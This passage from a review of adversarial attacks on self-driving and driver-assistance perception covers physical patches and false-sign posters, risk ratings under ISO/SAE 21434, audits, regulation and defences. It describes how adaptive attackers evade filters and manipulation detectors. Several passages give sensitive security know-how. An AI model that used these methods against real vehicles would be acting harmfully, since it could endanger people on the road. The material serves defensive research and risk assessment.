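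This is consistent with the prediction but doesn't prove it. The attack method was new, the cars may have been different models, and the speed-limit poster had fooled a public detector in almost every daytime frame, so its success may not have depended on memory. Wang and colleagues allow a closer comparison because SIB has both a hiding and a false-sign version. On unfamiliar models they calculate 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for the false sign, but they did not test the false sign on a car.

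Ma and colleagues also used a PASS simulation to test whether a false stop sign would make a car stop. The car stopped in all ten runs with their poster, but never with three older designs. The detector recognised the older designs only at short range, which left too little time to react. A single detection may be enough to display a sign on the dashboard, but it must come early to affect the driving.

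In the tests on production cars, both groups watched only the display and did not measure whether the car braked or changed speed. For driver assistance, their results therefore concern wrong information shown to a driver, who can still see the road. The same error could matter more in a car that uses the signs it reads to control its speed.

### When the rest of the software overrules the model

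The control software can also keep a model's error from changing how the car drives. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Henry Wong, Clement Fung and colleagues, tests attacks on three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. All three were entries in the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA simulator. The researchers assumed that the attacker has the camera model's weights but knows nothing about the other software, and can place one printed patch but not alter it afterwards.

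Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Against TCP, a patch of random noise had no effect, and neither did an optimised patch that ignored the simulator's lighting. The researchers switched off lighting effects on the patch, which makes the attack easier than it would be outdoors.

Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane on a straight road, or to make it miss a right turn, all failed at first, even though they fooled the models. TCP's model planned a path to the left, as intended, but the car did not follow it. Both TCP and NEAT compare the planned path with the direction of the next GPS point on the route, and if the two differ too much, they steer toward the GPS point instead. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the patch pushed the car out of its lane.

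Switching the rule off was not enough in NEAT. The researchers put this down to its PID controller, a common type that sets the steering from three things:

steering = A × (present error) + B × (sum of past errors) + C × (rate of change of the error),

where the error is the difference between the direction the car should take and the direction it is taking. When they replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, the controller let it through. The patch had produced only a weaker right turn. A larger or longer-lasting error might therefore have succeeded where the patch failed.

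Making the car stop may have been easier because the software uses the GPS rule to check the car's direction but has no similar rule against stopping on an open road. PlanFuzz exploited the same tendency to stop in hand-written planners.

The study covers only a few runs at two locations in one simulated town, so it shows that such rules can block an attack but not how often they would. The GPS rule also has little direct use in lane centring, which usually has no planned route for comparison.

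### An attacker who knows about the safeguard

In most of these tests, the attack failed against something its designer had not considered. RP2 (2018) and SIB (2019) target only the detector. Wong and colleagues deliberately gave their attacker the model's weights but not the rules. These failures are reassuring about attackers who target only the model, but they are weak evidence about attackers who have studied the rest of the system. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes a related point about AI models that predict how a scene will develop: resistance to random faults does not show resistance to an attacker who adapts.

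Safeguards have often failed when researchers designed an attack around them. Jia and colleagues exploited a tracker's memory by moving the vehicle's track instead of hiding the vehicle. Sato and colleagues knew that openpilot limits steering changes, and built a patch whose effect accumulated within that limit.

Spatial memorisation also seems to help attackers as well as hinder them. An attacker who knows about it can make false signs instead of hiding real ones, and the car will then keep a false sign in memory just as it would a real one. Anyone with the car and a spare sign can learn about it by repeating the experiment. Storing a sign only after several detections would make attacks with false signs harder again, but it would also make real signs easier to hide.

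The GPS rule may hold up better because it uses information that a patch cannot change. Wong and colleagues calculate that it makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of places in the simulated town, but the rule alone may not exclude them elsewhere. TCP's code is public, so an attacker could look up how large a deviation the rule allows and stay below it, or choose a junction where the GPS point lies in a dangerous direction. Someone able to send false GPS signals could attack the rule itself. Sun and colleagues' reactive display led TCP along the wrong route, although the two groups may not have run TCP with the same rules.

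Nobody has yet tested these options against the rule one by one. Wong and colleagues propose that researchers state what an attacker knows about a system's code and settings as well as its model. They also propose a public leaderboard where attackers and defenders compete on the same driving programs. An informative experiment would run each attack twice, once with an attacker who has only the model's weights and once with an attacker who also has the thresholds and fallback rules. For production cars, only the manufacturers, or testers they trust with the design, could run the second test.

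## Rating the risk: threat analysis, audits and vehicle rules

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, asks carmakers to carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) when they design a vehicle's electronic systems. They identify what needs protection, rate how difficult each attack would be, and decide what to do about each risk. The difficulty rating can include a score for how closely the company guards the design information an attacker would need.

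### From an asset to a decision

Berdich and Groza, in *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434*, carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for automatic emergency braking. In their example, a camera and radar unit measures the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. The driver-assistance computer uses these values to decide whether to brake and, if so, sends a request to the stability-control computer, which applies the brakes. The measurements and requests travel over the car's CAN network.

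The analysis begins with a list of assets, the things worth protecting. Berdich and Groza chose the network messages and assumed the software and hardware were already secure. For each message, they asked what would happen if an attacker altered or blocked it. They left out secrecy because the messages contain nothing private.

A damage scenario describes the harm an attack could cause. If someone alters the braking request, the car may brake for no reason or fail to brake for a pedestrian. If someone blocks the request, automatic braking stops working, but a warning light can alert the driver. Analysts rate each scenario's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Berdich and Groza used each scenario's highest rating across the four categories, which was severe for altered messages and moderate for blocked ones.

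Berdich and Groza also simulated attacks in which a child walks out from behind parked cars. The simulated car had an alarm that added up suspicious differences between reported and expected values. The attacker knew the alarm's threshold and stayed below it. When three versions of this attack altered the braking request, they caused collisions at 23 to 48 km/h. When the same three versions altered the measured distance instead, the car stopped two to five metres short of the child. Berdich and Groza still rated an altered distance as severe, which is defensible because the rating covers every way of altering the message.

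Next come the attack paths, the routes by which an attacker could reach the asset. Berdich and Groza rated an attack through the diagnostic connector or the cellular link as highly feasible, one through a USB port as medium, and one through a corrupted software update as low. They then calculated the risk as

R = 1 + I × F,

where the impact I is 0 (negligible), 1 (moderate), 1.5 (major) or 2 (severe), and the feasibility F is 0 (very low), 1 (low), 1.5 (medium) or 2 (high). Altering the braking request through the diagnostic connector gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the highest possible risk. Blocking it by the same route gives 3.

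Finally, the manufacturer decides how to treat each risk. It can avoid the risk by dropping the feature, reduce it with a security measure, share it with an insurer, or accept it. If it decides to reduce the risk, it sets a cybersecurity goal that the engineers must meet. It has to record its reasons for sharing or accepting a risk.

### Scoring the effort

*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists three ways to rate feasibility under the standard. Analysts can use CVSS, a general scoring system for software vulnerabilities, or consider only how close the attacker has to get. The third, the attack-potential method, adds up the effort an attack requires and is the only one with a separate score for knowledge of the design. The table shows the standard's example values, which appear in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) and, for equipment, in *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based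 Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
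| Equipment | From 0 for standard tools to 7 for specially made ones and 9 for several kinds of specially made ones |

Companies share restricted information with their partners, while only a few people have access to strictly confidential information. Analysts add the five scores. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The scoring steps are uneven. An attack that takes six months scores 13 points more than one that takes a month, which is more than the full range of the knowledge scale. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) uses a related standard that gives six months a score of 10 instead of 17. This seven-point difference is wider than the medium class, so totals from different guides are not comparable.

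The 2024 paper on camera attacks bases the knowledge score on whether an attack is white-box, grey-box or black-box. This can mislead, because those terms describe how much the attacker must know, while the score should reflect how hard that information is to get. For example, a white-box attack on openpilot requires complete knowledge of the model, but comma.ai publishes the model, so the score should be 0.

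Many attacks have several steps, which analysts draw as a tree. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores each step separately and combines the scores from the bottom up, because judging a whole tree at once is often unreliable. It also finds feasibility harder to assess than impact, since feasibility depends on the product's technical details.

### How a leak changes the rating

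A threat analysis might examine an attack on the lane centring of a car whose design is secret. The asset is the lane position that the perception model calculates. In the damage scenario, which is severe, the car steers into oncoming traffic. The attacker studies the design documents, prepares a road pattern like the Dirty Road Patch, and lays it on a public road.

The scores below are illustrative judgements on the standard's scale. They assume that an expert needs up to a month, that the road is easy to reach, and that the patch counts as specially made equipment.

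| | Documents confidential | Documents circulating among suppliers | Documents public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 25 | 21 | 18 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Low | Medium |
| Risk, with severe impact | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The leak raises the risk from 1 to 4 although the car has not changed. Under this formula, an attack with very low feasibility gets a risk of 1 however deadly it is, so a manufacturer might have accepted the risk while the documents were secret. After the leak, the manufacturer would have a strong reason to reduce it.

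The result depends on the analyst's other judgements. If the analyst rates access to the road as moderate instead of easy, the totals are 28, 24 and 21, and full publication raises feasibility only from very low to low. If the analyst treats the patch as ordinary printing and scores equipment at 0, the totals are 18, 14 and 11, and feasibility rises from medium to high. In both cases, full publication lowers the total by seven points. The low and medium classes each span fewer than seven points, so a fall of that size always moves an attack in either class to a higher feasibility class.

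A leak can also reduce the other scores. If an attacker would need six months to reverse-engineer the design, leaked documents that cut this to a month would take off another 13 points. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* describes the same effect when researchers publish an attack on a type of chip. The first attacker needs weeks or months of measurements, but later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment. In its examples, this lowers the combined scores for time and expertise by up to 16 points. If AI tools reduce the skill an attack requires, as André Weimerskirch expects, the expertise score will fall too. A rating therefore needs to be repeated whenever the knowledge available to attackers changes.

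*Automotive Hardware Attacks* rates the knowledge needed for every attack it scores as public, because outsiders carried out all of them without confidential information. The same reasoning applies to anything an owner can extract from a car, as the Berlin team did with Tesla's driving computer. Once someone has shown that extraction works, a manufacturer can no longer give secrecy full weight, although the time and skill needed for extraction still count.

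Feasibility also differs from likelihood, because the score does not measure whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) examined 107 reports of automotive vulnerabilities and incidents from February 2024 to March 2025. According to heise online's *BSI* (2025), 46 of the 59 reports the office classified came from security analyses or research, and criminal exploitation was still rare.

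### What architecture diagrams leave out

Analysts usually base a TARA on diagrams of a system's components and their connections. Ma, a security engineer at the self-driving technology company PlusAI, argues in *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving* that this misses the most dangerous flaws. A TARA might record that an attacker could send malformed sensor data to the positioning software. Someone reading the code might find that the software never checks the length of incoming data, that its shared memory has loose access controls, and that it accepts messages without authentication. The diagrams omit these details, so a TARA can cover every component shown and look complete without identifying the flaws.

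Ma also argues that an attack can succeed even when every component works as designed, as FusionRipper's false GPS signals did. A watchdog that stops the car when it detects a fault gives an attacker a way to stop the car. Engineers designed such safeguards for random faults, so a safety analysis may not have covered deliberate ones.

Ma argues from experience on a company blog and does not count how many TARAs miss such flaws, but the emergency-braking example supports the argument. Berdich and Groza protected the messages and assumed that the software was secure. If a pattern on the vehicle ahead made the perception model miscalculate the distance, the message carrying the wrong distance would still be genuine. They mention manipulated signs and lane markings and rate this path as at least medium, without showing the five scores. However, they link it to scenarios in which the braking system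 lacks data, not to those in which it has false data.

For a similar reason, Wallace Ruiz (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive*, recommends evaluating AI components as products in their own right. Wallace Ruiz, who works for the testing company DEKRA, points out that the model, its interfaces, the software that runs it and its update mechanism can all introduce weaknesses, and that a review of management processes alone would not examine these.

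But the standard does not limit a TARA to diagrams. Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that it requires companies to identify assets and threats and to rate impact and feasibility, but does not prescribe specific methods. Analysts can therefore list a model's weights and thresholds as assets and include a printed pattern as an attack path, as in the lane-centring example above. Ma would also keep the standard, and calls compliance "a necessary floor", but proposes probing the real system first and then recording the findings in the TARA.

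The reply is correct about the standard but only partly answers the complaint about practice. When a requirement leaves the method open, a company can meet it with either a shallow or a thorough analysis, and a reviewer who sees only the documents may not be able to tell which. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2026) lists two companion guidance documents in preparation, one on how rigorous the security work should be and the other on how to test the results.

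Ma recommends giving security engineers access to the code, which they often lack. If the system uses an AI model, someone also has to test the model itself, because reading the code is not enough.

### Fifty requirements and a trial audit

The BSI, the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT have tried to establish what an audit of vehicle AI should include. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) started from existing safety and security standards, which they found had no specific guidance for AI. They wrote 50 requirements covering performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation. They graded each by the four risk levels of ISO 26262, the standard for dangerous faults in vehicle electronics, so that an auditor can select those that suit a particular function.

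For the trial, they compared ten functions, from collision avoidance to driver monitoring. They considered lane keeping highly relevant to safety and simple to attack, but chose traffic-sign display because it was easier to test. They trained a common type of neural network to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign, then audited it against three of the 50 requirements.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
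|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | 2,580 images with simulated heavy rain; accuracy must exceed 90% | Failed, with 79% |
| The same | Digital adversarial attack; the same limit | Failed, with 21% |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Review of documents, code and data | Passed |
| The model's decisions can be explained and match the intended design | Maps of the image areas that influenced the model, for 60 images of each kind of sign | Passed |

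The trial shows that auditors can turn general requirements into tests with a clear result, but it is weak evidence about real products. The auditors trained the network themselves, without the varied images that developers often add to make a model more robust. They chose the 90% limit as an example and say experts would have to justify a real one. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 1, which is nearly a third of the full range and easy to see. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks are a greater threat and more important to test.

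The explanation test may also have been too easy to pass. The maps showed that the network relied on the centre of the image, but the images had been cropped around the sign, so the centre almost certainly contained it. The same network lost most of its accuracy under attack, so relying on the right part of a sign does not guarantee that a model will resist a pattern placed there.

The auditors' attack also requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor could not repeat it without them.

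Hammerschmidt's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* reported at the project's launch that the partners planned a follow-up with two use cases and, eventually, a modular technical guideline that could inform international vehicle rules. According to B2B Cyber Security, they planned to run the follow-up, AIMobilityAudit, until September 2024. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, a page by the consultancy ADVISORI, describes the outcome of AIMobilityAudit as a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria, and adds that standards still have significant gaps.

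In January 2025 the BSI submitted a document with a very similar purpose, its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. Prescribing a process instead of a fixed accuracy limit makes sense because a limit that suits a sign display may be far too low for lane centring. But a process also leaves more to the judgement of the company or auditor who applies it. The BSI has since drafted an AI audit framework that is not specific to vehicles. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the consultation on it ran until the end of August 2026.

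### SMIRK's checklist

Borg and colleagues, who developed the open-source pedestrian-braking system SMIRK, tried a self-assessment instead of an audit. They used the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2020. Its questions fall under seven headings, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. The team answered them for a fictional supplier that was developing SMIRK for a carmaker.

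They found most of the list applicable, including all the questions about robustness and safety. They set aside questions about interactive AI, because a braking system does not converse with the driver, and questions about effects on society as a whole, which a single supplier cannot control.

However, the assessment mostly refers to other procedures for resistance to attack. According to the assessment, SMIRK needs certification under ISO/SAE 21434, including penetration testing and outside audits by machine-learning experts. The carmaker would lead the main security effort because SMIRK depends on the vehicle's network. The supplier would manage reported vulnerabilities and provide security updates for as long as the system was in use.

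Borg and colleagues found ALTAI's detailed questions about attacks partly redundant, because an earlier question already covers certification. That judgement relies heavily on a standard that, according to Alagarswamy and colleagues, has no specific guidance for AI. For the expert audits, the assessment lists data poisoning and model inversion, an attack that recovers information about the training data, but not adversarial examples. SMIRK's design is entirely public, so a TARA would have to score knowledge of the item as 0. The self-assessment helped decide who should examine the system's security, but it did not test how well SMIRK resists attacks.

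### The rules in late 2026

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling cars in the European Union and other places that apply it. In the EU it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system as well as approval for each vehicle type. Audi (2025) says manufacturers must renew the certificate every three years and undergo additional annual audits. The regulation's text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) includes an annex of threats and corresponding mitigations. ISO/SAE 21434 is a standard, not a law, but companies commonly use it to show that they meet the regulation.

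UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver supervises. It requires a functional safety assessment, as do the UN rules on steering and emergency braking. But in November 2024 the British government told the UN vehicle forum that no UN framework existed for assessing AI in a safety-critical system (DfT, *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles*, 2024). Approval authorities therefore had to judge AI components without common guidance. Germany, China and several others supported a dedicated group on the subject, while the United States warned that a full set of AI rules would be premature.

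The forum had already adopted general recommendations in June 2024. According to UNECE (2024), these include assessing AI systems before deployment and renewing certification if an update significantly changes an approved function. A manufacturer that retrained its model after a leak might therefore have to seek approval again before replacing the old weights. By January 2026 a group on AI was at work, but UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* describes progress only on definitions and a collection of use cases.

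UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems, not driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan to amend it, with final drafts due by January 2029.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the first ISO specification devoted to the safety of AI in road vehicles. It was developed because the older standards for faults and for unsafe limitations do not sufficiently address the particular problems of AI, a gap that *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) also describes. The specification is voluntary and mainly covers errors and shortcomings in AI components rather than deliberate attacks.

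Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. However, Article 2 excludes products under EU vehicle-approval law from most of the Act's direct requirements, including Article 15. DEKRA (2025) omits this exception when it says that the Act classes driver-assistance systems as high-risk. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under vehicle-approval law, so the effect of Article 15 on cars depends on those future rules.

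Researchers have begun to work out what compliance might involve. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) links the Act's obligations to tests of data, models, processes and finished products, using an automotive system as its example. For language models in transport, *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (2026) proposes documented adversarial testing and protection of both the model and the hardware it runs on. Neither proposal is binding. The Act sets no minimum accuracy under attack, so a manufacturer that followed Article 15 voluntarily would still have to choose and justify its own, as the German auditors did with their 90%.

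## Defences in sensors and AI models

A manufacturer that sets its own target for accuracy under attack needs defences that can meet it. Such defences can reduce the system's accuracy when it is not under attack, slow it down or require new hardware. Any delay matters because perception has to be fast. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a deadline of 100 milliseconds for perception, and in that time a car at 108 km/h travels three metres.

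### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it, and teach it the correct answers to the attacked images. They look for the weights w that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of E(f_w(x + δ), y) ],

where x is a training image, y is its correct label, δ is a change the attacker could make, f_w is the model with weights w, and E is the model's error. The inner part is an attack, which searches for the most harmful change to each image. The outer part is ordinary training on the results. The developers alternate between them, because each improvement to the model makes the previous attack out of date. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to a driving policy, with difficult traffic in place of altered pixels.

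The finished model runs as fast as before, but it takes longer to train and loses some accuracy. When Wu and colleagues trained a common object detector against patches on stop signs, its average precision on ordinary images dropped from 0.562 to 0.539. This score falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

The main weakness is that the model learns to resist only the kinds of change it was trained on. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that stereo models retrained on known adversarial patterns resisted those patterns well, but were much less resistant to new ones designed for the retrained models. Bouzidi and colleagues found something similar in a planner trained on deliberately varied images. On one recorded drive it resisted a patch better than the other planners, losing 10.2% of its driving score, yet it remained highly vulnerable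 to digital changes.

Another approach is to train a sign classifier to imitate a vision-language model, which has learned from both pictures and text. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four classifiers trained this way were correct in 12 of 16 tests, compared with 6 for the ordinary versions. The researchers had not designed the bars for the classifiers they tested, so the result is little evidence of how well the newly trained classifiers would resist an attacker who has their weights.

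### Filtering the image

Filters are meant to remove the attack before the image reaches the model. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) detects areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in many adversarial patches, and smooths them. JPEG compression discards fine detail throughout the image. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a second neural network to find the patch, then masks it out.

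Wu and colleagues measured what these methods cost when there is no attack.

| Defence | Average precision on ordinary images | Computing time, relative to the detector alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 0.539 | 1 |
| LGS | 0.472 | 1.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.537 | 6.7 |
| SAC | 0.558 | 5.6 |

LGS is fast but damages ordinary images, while SAC preserves accuracy but takes much longer.

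Filters that search for patches can also mistake real objects for attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on images of pedestrians. NutNet did best, raising average precision under attack from 31% to 77%. But when Ma and colleagues tried NutNet against their false-sign posters, the attack still succeeded 44% of the time and the detector recognised only 4% of genuine signs. A more cautious filter, NAPGuard, kept 97% of genuine signs but let 83% of the attacks through.

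The difference probably depends on what the filter has to protect, because a traffic sign is a bold printed pattern like a patch and a pedestrian is not. Ma and colleagues suggest making sign detectors rely more on text, since people rely on it heavily and the tested detectors relied more on shape and colour. An attacker would then have to put readable text on the poster, which people would be more likely to notice.

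### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Without a defence, the attacker chooses a pattern P to minimise A(f(x_P)), where x_P is the image containing the pattern, f is the model and A is the attack loss. If the car filters the image with D first, the attacker minimises

A(f(D(x_P))) + a × (whatever D looks for in P),

where the number a sets how hard the attacker tries to avoid the filter's attention.

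LGS has been shown to fail against smooth patches. Against ordinary patches on pedestrians, it raised average precision from 31% to 72%. Zheng and colleagues then added a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and the resulting smooth patches bypassed LGS much more easily. This penalty is common even in attacks on undefended models. Wu and colleagues also got smooth patterns past LGS, and defeated SAC with realistic patches of irregular shape.

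A test against an unaware attacker therefore measures how well a defence works while it is secret. Once a manufacturer installs it in cars, anyone who extracts the software can study the defence.

Jedi and Zmask held up better in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. Jedi looks for areas with unusually disordered detail, and Zmask looks for unusually strong responses inside the model. An attacker who suppresses these features also weakens the patch. However, both were less effective than LGS against ordinary patches, with average precision below 60%.

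PAD, which finds patches with a large general-purpose image model, was among the best defences against ordinary patches and also resisted adaptive ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this resistance partly to the difficulty of calculating gradients through such a complex model. An attacker may find a way to approximate the gradients, so this protection is weaker than it seems. In tests with printed patches, PAD did worse than several other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches. It also needs about 30 seconds per image.

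### A different model for every frame

AdROD, Wu and colleagues' defence, changes the detector faster than an attacker can study it. A small network converts random numbers into slight adjustments to the detector's weights. The same numbers determine how the software shuffles pixels within small blocks of the image, and each adjusted detector is trained to work with images shuffled its way. Ten such detectors process each frame. A patch seldom fools all ten, so disagreement between them suggests an attack.

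This follows Kerckhoffs's advice about ciphers. The defence is meant to work even if the attacker knows the whole design except the random numbers, which the car can easily replace with every frame.

In a test with patched stop signs, the attack succeeded in 73% of frames against the original detector. Varying the weights alone reduced this to 61%, shuffling the pixels alone reduced it to 50%, and doing both reduced it to 20%. The combined version accepted any object reported by any of its ten detectors, so false detections lowered its average precision to 0.424. Using disagreement among the detectors to separate attacked objects from ordinary false detections brought average precision back up to 0.541 without weakening the protection.

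Running all ten detectors takes 13 times as long as running one. Together they process only 5.4 frames a second on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact computer for robots and vehicles. Wu and colleagues therefore made a second version that normally runs only the original detector and switches on the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears for more than three frames. It processes 69 frames a second in normal driving and an average of 14 under attack. With printed patches outdoors, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames. In a closed-loop simulation, the car stopped safely at a patched stop sign.

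The trigger works only if the detector has detected the object at least once, which is often realistic because patches tend to work only at short range. But an attacker who knew about the trigger might make the object appear to drift sideways instead of disappearing, as Jia and colleagues did when they hijacked a tracker. AdROD also does not address false signs, because Wu and colleagues designed it to recover objects that are really there.

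### What a patch certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the answer. The proof covers adaptive attacks of that kind, including ones not yet invented. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied one such defence, PatchCleanser, to German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*.

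PatchCleanser hides parts of the image behind square masks. If a patch is p pixels wide and the masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

p + s − 1

pixels wide for some mask to cover the whole patch, wherever it is. For images 128 pixels wide and a patch of 20 pixels, Saxena and colleagues used 36 masks, each 38 pixels wide and 19 pixels from the next.

The defence runs the classifier once with each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it accepts that answer. Otherwise, for each answer that differs from the majority, it keeps the mask that produced the answer and tries a second mask in every position. If one of these answers never changes, the defence accepts it; otherwise it accepts the majority answer.

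Suppose the classifier classifies a clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. If someone adds a patch, the mask that covers it leaves the same picture as it would on the clean sign, so the classifier still gives the correct answer, whatever a second mask hides. A wrong answer cannot pass the second test, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and produce the correct answer. The final answer is therefore correct, whatever is printed on the patch.

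With a normally trained classifier, the proof held for at most 4.8% of signs. A single mask could hide the digits on a speed limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues retrained the classifier on images with pairs of masks, placed most often near the centre, and the proof then held for 60% of signs. They also tested the defended classifier on signs with actual patches, designed for the undefended classifier, and it read 85.7% of them correctly.

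This protection makes the classifier less accurate in ordinary driving. The normally trained classifier misread 0.8% of clean signs without the defence, while the retrained one misread 6.3% with the defence. Masking also conflicts with Ma and colleagues' advice to rely more on text, because the classifier has to recognise a sign even when a mask covers part of the text.

The guarantee applies to one square patch covering at most 2.4% of the image. It would not apply to the two bars in the vision-language experiment, which covered about 19% of the sign. Larger masks would extend the guarantee to larger patches but hide more of the sign. *CertMask* (2025), which proposes a way of arranging the masks that needs less computation, leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

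The proof also requires the correct label, so certification is only a way of evaluating the defence, as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains. Developers can calculate that the defence protects 60% of a test collection, but a car on the road doesn't have the correct label for the sign ahead, so it can't check whether that sign is protected.

A weaker kind of certificate guarantees only that a harmful patch will set off a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to some images that the model misclassifies even without a patch. A warning may be enough in a car with driver assistance if the driver has time to respond.

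Certification is harder for a detector that has to find objects anywhere in the scene. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, took 97 times as long as the detector alone in Wu and colleagues' comparison. On the Jetson, that would be about 1.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 108 km/h travels about 40 metres. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with one patch, ObjectSeeker raised average precision from 32% to 69%, while NutNet, which is uncertified, reached 87%. These tests favour NutNet because they cover one known attack, whereas ObjectSeeker's certificate covers every patch within its limits.

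### Detecting manipulated camera images

A detector of manipulated input raises an alarm instead of repairing the image. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents one for end-to-end driving models. The detector does not need access to the driving model's internal calculations, so it is easier to add to an existing system.

The AD² detector uses two successive frames from each of three cameras with overlapping views. A neural network reduces each frame to 64 numbers. One part then checks whether the three views are consistent, and another checks whether the scene has changed plausibly since the previous frame. The detector labels the current frame as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or digitally added ghost objects.

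On a single simulated route of 1,130 metres, a continuous blur attack cut the score of the driving model TransFuser from 100 to 0.13. Altering about two frames a second was enough to cause dangerous driving in some runs.

AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each on a workstation graphics card. The test used a different route from the training data, but the same simulator and three attacks. AD² has no label for any other attack, so it might classify one as normal. Two anomaly detectors that had not been trained on the attacks could not tell the ghost-object images from normal ones, so recognising an unfamiliar attack may be much harder.

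There were no false alarms among the 1,780 normal samples, but a standard statistical rule puts the highest false-alarm rate consistent with this result at about 3/1,780, or 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that rate could still mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

Sahu and colleagues assume the attacker does not know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise makes difficult. This is plausible for those two attacks but does not apply to the ghost objects, which an attacker adds digitally. An attacker who knew about the detector could optimise the ghost objects against both it and the driving model. If the car stopped when the alarm went off, as Sahu and colleagues suggest it might, an attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose to stop the car.

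### Checks inside the sensor

Some attacks succeed before the AI model receives an image, so the best place to stop them may be the sensor. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that existing defences did not work against their repeating patterns, which make stereo cameras misjudge distance. They propose detecting and suppressing false distances while the camera is running, using similarity scores that measure how well parts of the left and right images match.

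Checking the match scores addresses the cause more directly than retraining does, because the scores can reveal an ambiguous match even if the pattern is new. But harmless patterns such as striped fences could also trigger the check. If the check discards the distance to a real obstacle, the car needs another way to measure that distance.

Domeke and colleagues developed a software check against their pulsed-light attack, which disrupts cameras that merge several exposures. The software compares each exposure's brightness with a clean or recent reference. If one exposure differs too much, the software leaves it out and builds the picture from the others.

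In 756 simulated night-time cases, the check found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. It reduced the typical error in the picture's brightness from 60% to 13%. However, the researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures. A real attack may affect several at once, and sudden harmless changes in light could also make the exposures inconsistent. If the software uses recent frames as its reference, an attacker might increase the light gradually until the reference is wrong, much as the FusionRipper attack exploited a positioning filter. Domeke and colleagues also suggest randomly varying the exposure timing, but they did not test this.

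The random timing and fingerprinting in newer lidars work better against injected points than against a flood of pulses. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, neither is enough to prevent failures such as missing a pedestrian. The paper proposes a method that uses the full waveform, the record of light received over time, instead of the points calculated from it.

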